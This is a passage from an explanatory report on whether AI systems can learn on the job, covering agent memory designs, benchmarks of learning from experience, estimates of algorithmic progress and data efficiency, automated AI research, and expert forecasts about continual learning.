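4. It puts those summaries at the top of the agent's input.

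*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of such memories, argues that they let a fixed model keep improving. For example, an agent can save a successful use of a tool and reuse it later instead of working it out again.

Developers release new models often. PYMNTS's *Meta Raises Its AI Game as Google Opens Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Meta released its Muse Wonder models and Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public within a week. A new model may contain information about more recent events and have better general skills, but it contains no information about a company's private code unless its developer trained it on that code.

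### An agent's first week in a codebase

Suppose an agent starts work at an online shop on a Monday. Its first task is to stop the shop from accepting orders for negative quantities. The agent adds a check that stops the program with a general error message. A colleague rejects the change and explains that invalid orders must raise the shop's own OrderError, because the billing software looks for it. The agent fixes its code.

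The following Monday, someone asks the agent to stop the shop from accepting expired discount codes. The same rule applies, but whether the agent follows it depends on how the product stores experience.

- If the original session is still open, the whole conversation may be in the input, and the agent can apply the rule. If the session became too long, the product may have replaced the conversation with a summary that leaves the rule out.
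- If the agent kept notes, the result depends on what it wrote. "Use OrderError for negative quantities" doesn't cover discount codes, but "use OrderError for every invalid order" does.
- If the agent searches past tasks, it compares a description of discount codes with one about quantities. They have few words in common, so the search may miss the correction.
- If the product stored nothing, the agent will probably make the same mistake again.

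The weights are the same as a week earlier in all four cases, unless the company has switched models. An employee would probably remember the correction and the reason for it. She would also have picked up things nobody told her, such as which tests fail at random and which colleague understands the billing software. But she would have forgotten details that the agent's files keep word for word.

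*RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) tests whether memory systems pick up habits that a user shows but never states. The researchers rewrote the instructions of one system, LangMem, to look for these habits. Its score on repeated procedures rose by 7.1 points, about as much as it normally varied between runs, and remained well below the 88.9 scored by another system, BRIDGE. Memory design therefore matters a great deal, even when the model's weights are fixed.

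An agent can also apply a lesson to the wrong task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested agents on 12 rounds of code repairs of several recurring kinds. The same saved skill could raise or lower overall performance, depending only on whether the agent retrieved it for every kind of repair or just the kind it came from.

### Tests of whether agents improve with experience

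In *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa, Glaze and colleagues give agents six series of related problems. Each series has a hidden pattern that an agent can discover from early problems and use in later ones. In the database series, for instance, prices for electronics are in cents and other prices are in dollars. Halfway through, the researchers change some of the tables, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

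A strong model may do well without learning anything from the series. The researchers therefore ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. They measured how much of the possible improvement the experience brought:

$$g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

The first two quantities are the average scores with and without experience, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average. A system that scores 0.4 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 0.15/0.6, or 25%.

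The best of the 12 systems, with an average gain of 25.4%, simply kept its whole history in the input of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model. The gains below are calculated from its raw scores.

| Series | Problems | What an agent can learn | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | 12 | Growth rates of products and cities | 71% |
| Database questions | 40 | How the tables store information | 25% |
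| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones | 24% |
| Bugs in two codebases | 19 | Where the relevant code and tests are | 23% |
| Disease studies | 20 | What predicts survival across studies | 7% |
| Poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed habits | 3% |

Without the sales forecasts, the average would be only 16%. But the maximum does not represent human performance. An agent would have to fix every bug in a single step to reach it in the codebase series, which no employee could do either.

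The codebase series is the most similar to the online shop. A system earns 1 point for fixing a bug in one step, 0.75 for fixing it in the 11th of 40 allowed steps, and nothing for leaving it unfixed. Sonnet's average rose from 0.37 to 0.51 when it kept its history, but four of the 12 systems did worse with experience than without it.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems, but their results support this for only some of the systems they tried. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost more than three times as much as keeping the full history with the same model. But Mem0, which extracts and searches memories, gained 20.2%, almost the same as the full history's 20.1%. Mem0 also gained the most in the codebase series.

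Some agents overreacted to the latest feedback. In the sales series, one concluded that its sales forecast for a bed frame in New York had been too high, so it predicted almost no growth for five years. After the next score, it concluded that its forecast had been too low and predicted growth of about 16% a year. Others failed to use information they already had. In the disease series, an agent had relevant evidence from earlier studies in its notes but submitted identical estimates for 28 groups of patients. Agents also kept relying on early assumptions that feedback had shown to be wrong.

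Keeping notes sometimes made performance much worse. Sonnet won about 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 poker hands when it started each hand afresh, but only 115 when it kept a notepad. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) calls this kind of decline "agent aging". An agent's answers may become less reliable as its memories become outdated or lose detail, even if it sounds as confident as before.

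Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, examined what makes experience useful by testing agents on series of tasks. In some series, the solution to an early task is deliberately part of a later one. These clearly showed differences between memory designs in coding, research and language tasks. In series without this arrangement, memory often brought little gain and sometimes made agents worse. The best listed accuracy on one group of coding tasks was 66.7% the first time through and 64.6% the second time. Those figures come without scores for agents that had no memory, so they don't show how much memory helped.

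Newer models also struggle to turn experience into better results. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), Qin, Deng and colleagues gave five agents series of machine learning problems, with half an hour for each. A quarter of the way through, agents that kept their experience led fresh copies by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly lower with experience than without it, though by little more than the normal variation between runs.

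In these tests, then, experience mostly saved time, which can still be valuable. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) reports that stored experience cut an agent's average number of calls on a set of office tasks from 30–72 to 14–28, and raised scores in all 18 comparisons. In one hard task, an agent without memory made 96 calls and failed, while one that had stored the right procedure succeeded in 11. Experience may also matter more in a project that takes months, because an agent starting without it can't catch up in half an hour.

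*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) found that agents in simulated physical environments used practice on basic tasks to do better on harder ones, but that additional experience did not consistently help. Changing a model's weights is not a simple solution either. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* tested systems on updates about news, software and users' changing preferences, and found systematic failures both in systems that search stored text and in systems that train on it.

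### How far models have come with fixed weights

Despite these weaknesses, models have become very good at some of the hardest intellectual work. In July 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

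The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems, because Epoch AI had corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. The corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect solver would still have scored 58%.

METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on each task and fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

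$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, and $\beta$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If $h$ is four hours and $\beta$ is 0.6, the model succeeds on about 35% of eight-hour tasks. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 48 minutes or less, so a long horizon doesn't mean that a model is reliable.

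In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that it can't reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks.

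METR's tasks mostly compare models with skilled newcomers, because the people it times know the field but not the particular project. In 2025, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR asked outside programmers to fix a few problems in METR's own code. The outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The sample is small, but it suggests how much an employee gains from knowing a codebase. A model could match a good newcomer on every task and still be far behind someone who has worked on the project for a year.

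FrontierMath and METR's tasks don't require a model to improve over months of use. Gains on them also don't show that models now need less training data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel attributes most of the progress to more and better data, and doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in training.

### Why repeatable tasks improve fastest

Patel finds it strange that models have improved more slowly at using ordinary computer programs than at coding and mathematics, since it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item or filed a tax return. His explanation is that developers also need tasks they can repeat cheaply many times from the same starting point. They can give a thousand agents identical copies of a codebase, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through its checkout.

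The need for repetition comes partly from how reinforcement learning works. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and training compares each attempt with the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

$r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the steps in it. If two of eight attempts succeed, $A_i$ is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If all eight fail, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from them. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts on average has a 5% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but a 99% chance in a thousand. Patel says developers use hundreds to thousands of attempts per task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

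Results on OSWorld, a test of computer use, partly support Patel. In 2024 Tianbao Xie and colleagues reported that people completed 72% of its tasks and the best model 12%. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a revised version. That is fast progress by most standards, but OSWorld runs on simulated computers that a developer can copy and reset, the kind of environment Patel expects models to master. He thinks models may soon master computer use in general, because they could build realistic copies of popular programs to practise on.

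Other skills are harder to practice repeatedly. A lawyer may wait two years to find out whether a strategy worked, and can't try the same case again with a different opening argument. Patel's other examples are winning elections and building companies. He argues that a system needs to be sample-efficient to learn such skills directly, because it gets so few attempts. Alternatively, general habits learned from repeatable tasks could transfer to these skills. Meta is trying to train one such habit. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that Muse Wonder learned to try other approaches when a task such as booking a restaurant goes wrong, according to dpa-AFX's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder AI Model With Paid Plans* (2026).

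### What the training costs

Reinforcement learning also needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, so developers first pay people to demonstrate the tasks. Data companies hire specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, draft securities filings and write market research. The specialists write sample answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. Patel says the companies supplying this material earn billions of dollars a year. He cites no published figures for this or for his estimate that each skill requires hundreds of experts.

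Engineers now collect many examples of specialists' reasoning and train a model to imitate them. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this practice to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which engineers wrote down specialists' rules by hand. Millidge takes the current effort as a sign that models still lack the core learning ability that AGI would need.

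### Whether the inefficiency matters

On one view, none of this is a serious obstacle. A person who had to read every public codebase before becoming a competent programmer would not be worth training, as Patel puts it, but a company trains a model once and uses it in billions of sessions. If preparing a model for a common skill costs $10 million, that is one cent per session over a billion sessions. The user cares about how well the model learns within a session, and inputs may eventually become long enough to hold a record of the first six months of a job.

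A comment under *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that even if a model needs a thousand times as much experience as a person, tens of thousands of copies could gather it in parallel. The copies could identify a missing skill, build practice tasks and train on the results, so the group might learn a new job faster than a person. The commenter accepts that this would not work for fighting a war, because a thousand copies can't each gain experience in a separate war.

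The opposing view is that too much work is specific to one workplace for separate training on each task to be practical. Patel describes a dinner where a biologist said she had been deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher replied that training a model for that would be easy. Patel answers that nobody would build a training programme for how one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. If the $10 million skill were useful in only 5,000 sessions, each session would cost $2,000. People are valuable because a colleague can teach them such a task in a few minutes.

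Patel also argues that the laboratories' spending counts against AGI arriving soon, because they would have no reason to pay to train models to use Excel if models would shortly learn on the job. This argument is weaker than it sounds, since a company can profit from that training now even if a better learner makes it obsolete in two years, and Patel agrees that it makes sense to teach common tools once. His point about local work is stronger, and OpenAI seems to have met the same problem. According to a report in The Information, summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*, OpenAI is building a system of shared business definitions so that its agents have to guess less about company data.

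Training in advance plus good notes may be enough for work that is similar everywhere, and such work could make up much of what an economic definition of AGI requires. For local work, a fixed model has to learn from its input and its notes. The biologist could test this by showing it twenty labelled slides and comparing its performance with that of a new assistant who had seen the same twenty. In the longer tests by Asawa and colleagues and Qin and colleagues, agents learned something from experience but used it unevenly. This is evidence that current systems lack an ability that much work requires. But it doesn't show that the ability has to come from human-like learning, because many failures came from misusing information already in the input or notes.

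### What users can't see

Observing deployed products can't settle the argument, because AI developers disclose little about training. If an assistant identifies macrophages better in June than in January, it may have learned from its notes, or its developer may have released a new model or bought ten thousand labelled slides to train it on. Only the first would be learning on the job. A customer could check for it by running the same version of the model with its memory emptied, but could not find out how much data the model needed to acquire the skill, because that depends on how many similar examples and practice attempts went into training.

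## Research trends, surveys and forecasts on whether the gap will close

Researchers can estimate from published figures how quickly training has improved overall. They call this improvement algorithmic progress and usually measure it as the yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level. The rates are high, but they don't show that the gap between machines and people will soon close, because they measure savings in computation rather than data. Training a model to the same level on the same text with half the computation would count as twofold progress, even though the model would still need as much data as before.

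### How quickly training gets cheaper

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of predicting text. They adapted the Chinchilla law so that each weight and each training token counts for more as the years pass:

$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{g_N t})^{a}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{g_D t})^{b}}$$

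Here $t$ is the number of years since a reference date, and $g_N$ and $g_D$ are the yearly rates at which new methods make better use of weights and data. The computation needed for a given loss then falls by a factor of $e^{g_N + g_D}$ a year. Ho and colleagues found that it halved about every 8 months, which is roughly a threefold reduction each year. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly reduction by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3. A recalculation with newer data, listed in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, widened that range to between 1.5 and 64.

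*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation, the paper measures how scores rise with computation within three families of Llama models, since the models in each family share the same methods and data. Ten times more computation raised the score by about 0.39 on average. Among leading models, better methods added 0.297 a year at a fixed amount of computation, which is equivalent to multiplying computation by $10^{0.297/0.39}$, or about 6, each year. This estimate depends heavily on the choice of family. Two of them give 4 and 5 times a year, the third gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

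The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper estimates how quickly the training computation needed to match an existing level of capability falls. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less training computation than any earlier model. The computation needed falls 16-fold a year by the median slope and nearly 60-fold by a weighted average. Individual slopes range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and several rest on only two models.

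In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. Without them, the median stayed at 16× and the average fell to 44×, and the critic conceded the point. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's answers, is a better reason for caution. It saves those developers a lot of computation, but only because somebody else has already trained the larger model.

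*The Price of Progress* (2025) instead uses the prices that companies charged to run open models between April 2024 and November 2025. After allowing for cheaper hardware, it estimates a roughly threefold improvement a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which also quotes a guess of about fourfold from Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. The agreement with the 2024 figure is partly a coincidence, since the cost of running a finished model differs from the cost of training one.

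| Estimate | What it measures | Improvement a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining computation for a given loss | 3 times | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training computation for a given capability score | 6 times | 1–50 |
| MIRI | Training computation to catch up | 16–60 times | 2–200, around an overall guess of 20 |
| Epoch AI | All training computation, as a best guess | 10 times | 2–50 |

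These rates may also fall if training budgets stop growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with the budget, from 6.3 times at $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations to 26 times at $3 \times 10^{16}$. If that trend continues up to a typical large budget of 2023, the switch to transformers alone cuts the computation needed by a factor of 352. At $10^{16}$ operations, ten years of better algorithms may have produced only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain expected from faster chips. So part of what looks like steady invention may be one or two old inventions becoming more useful as budgets rise. However, the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, which is a long way to extend results from small experiments.

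### What is known about the trend in data

In the 2024 formula, the same saving in computation can come from better use of weights ($g_N$), better use of data ($g_D$) or both, and forecasts of sample efficiency depend heavily on the split. Patel's lowest estimate of the human advantage is a thousandfold, or about ten doublings. If progress continued at the measured pace, models would catch up in seven years if all of it had come from data, in fourteen if weights and data had contributed equally, and never if it had all come from weights.

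Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's review, reports that data usually accounted for most of the gain in the fit. But the uncertainty was very large, and small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse the result. The formula also can't distinguish a better learner from better text, since a model trained on clearer text would need less of it even if it learned no faster.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment on Patel's website, separates the effect of newer text from that of newer training recipes. It takes one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trains small models on combinations of them, and scores the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Newer text reduced the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15,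 or 1.57 per year, not the 44 that multiplying the separate gains would give.

The recipes alone improved by a factor of 1.24 a year. At that rate, reducing the data needed a thousandfold would take 32 years, even if every reduction in computation brought an equal reduction in data. However, small models probably benefit more than large ones from clean text, because they have less capacity to spare for useless text. The experiment also doesn't measure how much the recipes helped make very large training runs possible, which may have been their main contribution.

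The NanoGPT speedrun gives more reason for hope. In this contest, which Keller Jordan started in 2024, entrants try to train a small model to a set loss as fast as they can. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes almost all the improvement to fewer arithmetic operations. In one version of the contest, model size hardly changed, so the savings must have come mostly from using fewer training tokens. In the original version, the starting code needed 10 billion tokens, and by early 2025 entrants needed about 0.7 billion. Some of that reduction came from fixing a wasteful starting point, but researchers can evidently cut data use quickly when a contest rewards it. The rapid gains in NanoGPT Slowrun, which directly rewards using less data, also suggest this.

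In 2021 Florian Dorner measured the trend directly in reinforcement learning by collecting the learning curves of programs that played Atari games or controlled simulated bodies. The practice they needed to reach a given score halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task. At that rate, ten halvings would take between 4 and 15 years. Much of the improvement came from programs that partly replaced real practice with computation, by reusing old experience or practising inside a world model. EfficientZero V2 also does this.

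Companies don't publish comparable figures for their largest models. Epoch AI finds that language data sets grow 3.7-fold a year, but this doesn't show that learners are getting worse, because a developer with a more efficient learner would still want more text. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues from indirect evidence that data must be driving progress. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and he reasons that rivals can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't copy its training tricks. That is plausible, though employees who change companies also take ideas with them.

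The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months suggests that models have clearly become better at learning within a session. Learning that persists across sessions has no agreed measure, so a forecast about human-like learning has to specify which kind it covers.

### Whether AI systems could solve the problem themselves

According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers work out how to make learning more efficient. How soon this could happen depends on how well AI systems can already do research, and most figures on that come from the companies themselves.

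OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". By this OpenAI means a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose the research priorities. A person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

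Anthropic said the same month that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. If the 26% is a share of time, and Claude's part took no time while the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

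In an independent check, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result. Two cases are very few, and the original authors may favour their own way of answering the question. Still, the agents were weak at the open-ended part of research, which matters most here because finding a better way to learn can't be written as a well-defined task.

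Some researchers expect a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the methods that produce better AI systems. A simple model shows when that would accelerate. Let $E$ be all the research effort so far and $S$ the efficiency of the methods it has produced, with

$$S \propto E^{\,r}$$

If AI systems do all the research, and more efficient methods allow proportionally more of them to run, then new research effort arrives at a rate proportional to efficiency, $S$. The time needed to double cumulative effort, $E$, is then proportional to $E^{1-r}$. After a thousandfold increase in $E$, the next doubling takes a quarter as long as the first if $r = 1.2$, and four times as long if $r = 0.8$. Epoch AI reviews published estimates of $r$, some above 1 and some below.

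Ho thinks those estimates contain two errors with opposite effects on $r$. They assume that efficiency triples each year, and a higher growth rate would raise $r$. They also attribute gains to research effort that may have come from larger training runs, and correcting for this would lower $r$. On balance, he now considers a runaway loop less likely than he did before. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining.

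Sample efficiency may be one of the easier targets for automated research. A program can score it without human judgment, and a test on 100 million tokens takes little enough compute to run thousands of times. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly suggests that automated researchers could improve the selection of training text by trial and error. But ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, as one of the people who trained GPT-4.5 has said, and checking them in large models takes a lot of compute.

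Continual learning is a worse fit because testing whether a system keeps improving over six months of work may take six months, or require a simulation that compresses those months into days without losing what makes them difficult. The plan is also somewhat circular. Human researchers get better by working on a problem for years, so an AI system may need much of the missing ability before it can develop the rest.

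### What surveys of experts asked

The most relevant survey result comes from a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) panel on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, about two-thirds of whom were academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

This is a large majority, but the question was imprecise. A respondent might have taken "current approaches" to mean only larger versions of GPT-4, or might have included reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which was just becoming important. Someone who expected a few modest additions to today's networks to be enough could also have answered "unlikely". The result shows that most respondents thought something was missing, but not that they thought it was a human way of learning.

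The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked its panel of experts about AGI in April and May 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

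The institute later wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. That is a good reason to discount late dates somewhat. But developers can train for benchmarks, so experts could be too pessimistic about benchmark results and still be right about learning on the job.

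Surveys also age quickly. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026, but the respondents had answered in December 2024, when the first reasoning models were a few months old. Its earlier surveys show how easily the answers change. In 2022, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, 2,778 researchers gave the same odds for 2047.

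The wording of the question changed the answer even more. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for automating every task but 2116 for automating every occupation, though the two are nearly the same achievement. People who give answers 69 years apart to such similar questions don't have a settled forecast, so the median of their answers deserves little weight as a date. The answers are better evidence that experts disagree and that few of them feel sure.

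### Named forecasters and their reasons

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now heads Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away. His main argument for a human advantage is that people learn quickly even in fields such as mathematics and programming, for which evolution can't have prepared them. He takes this as a sign that people have a better learning method and not just better priors. A very general prior could explain the same fact, but today's networks would still lack it.

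Andrej Karpathy, another member of OpenAI's founding team, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He compared a day's experience to text in a model's input. He described sleep as a process that distils some of that experience into the brain's weights, and said language models have no equivalent. He nonetheless thinks the problem is tractable. Transformer quotes him as saying that continual learning is "three or four or five" big papers away.

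Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun want larger changes. Sutton estimates that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital. He wants a system with a trillion weights that learns throughout its life on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. LeCun said in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He argues that they learn from descriptions of the world and never acquire a good model of the world itself.

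In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he argues that what a model learns on the job has to end up in its weights. A model's record of everything it has read keeps growing with use, while a person compresses experience, which helps her to generalise. He adds that companies use 30–50% of their computing power to run models for customers and learn almost nothing from it, although those sessions show which mistakes the models make in real work. If he is right, companies have a strong commercial reason to solve the problem, which might bring his forecast date forward.

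Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning is easier than it looks, according to the publication Transformer. He did not publish the evidence. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Their case draws on past results, in which larger models and more training overcame several problems in language processing that had been considered fundamental.

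The view of Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, falls between those of the two groups. In January 2026 he gave AGI an even chance of arriving by the end of the decade and said it might need one or two more breakthroughs, of which continual learning could be one. His view fits the experimental evidence fairly well, since several partial solutions exist and nobody has combined them, but it is the hardest of these positions to prove wrong.

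Nearly all of these people have an interest in the answer. Amodei and Hassabis sell the current kind of model. Sutton, LeCun and Sutskever lead or helped to found companies whose appeal to investors depends on that kind falling short. These motives are a reason to give more weight to arguments that others can check and to people who speak against their own interest, though they don't make anyone's arguments wrong. Ali Behrouz, who led the work on *Nested Learning*, spoke against his own interest when an investor asked how far his method went towards continual learning. He answered that it might be enough, "but I doubt that".

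Forecasts that extend past trends can miss a change of method. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made in September 2024 from earlier capability scores would have been too low for the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived. From their own trend, they project that models will be able to complete tasks about 17 weeks long by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. This forecast assumes that a trend fitted mostly to tasks lasting minutes or hours will hold for tasks lasting months, where learning along the way matters most.

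### The prediction that continual learning would be solved in 2026

Transformer reported early in 2026 that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" that year. This is the easiest of the forecasts to check, although he didn't define "satisfying". A fair test might be whether a model can work at one job for several weeks, end up clearly better at it than a fresh copy of itself, and lose none of its other abilities.

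No system described in public by December 2026 had passed such a test. In May, Andrew Lampinen wrote in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that people increasingly saw continual learning as one of the areas where AI was furthest behind humans. When Asawa and colleagues tested agents on series of related problems, the best system gained only a quarter of the possible improvement from experience. In October, in the largest published test of turning documents into weights, the method still failed on texts much longer than those it was trained on. In November, the NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) described a world model that LeCun helped develop, which adjusts while it plans when the lighting or an object's weight differs from what it learned in training. This ability is useful for a robot, but learning a job would require much more.

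Some products do learn from use in a narrow sense. Cursor, which makes a code editor, said in September 2025 that it was training its autocomplete model on which suggestions users accepted and releasing new versions throughout the day. This shows that a company can update a deployed model continually, but not that a model can learn how one office works from a few corrections. Cursor's system learned one skill from hundreds of millions of requests a day, and every user got the same model.

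Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that systems still needed to be able to collect their own training data from new experiences, work out what problem they face, and absorb new knowledge without overwriting the old. The year's published methods made the most progress on the last of these. On the public evidence, Douglas's prediction failed, but Anthropic or another company may have gone further in private, so he could still turn out to have been right about what was possible in 2026.

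*When Memories Get Good* made the more modest forecast that better notes and longer inputs would make a practical form of continual learning "quite useful over 2026 and 2027". That forecast has held up better so far. Stored experience saved agents a good deal of time in several of the year's tests, and GPT-6 Astra's notes helped it learn unfamiliar games. Neither result required changing the model's weights.
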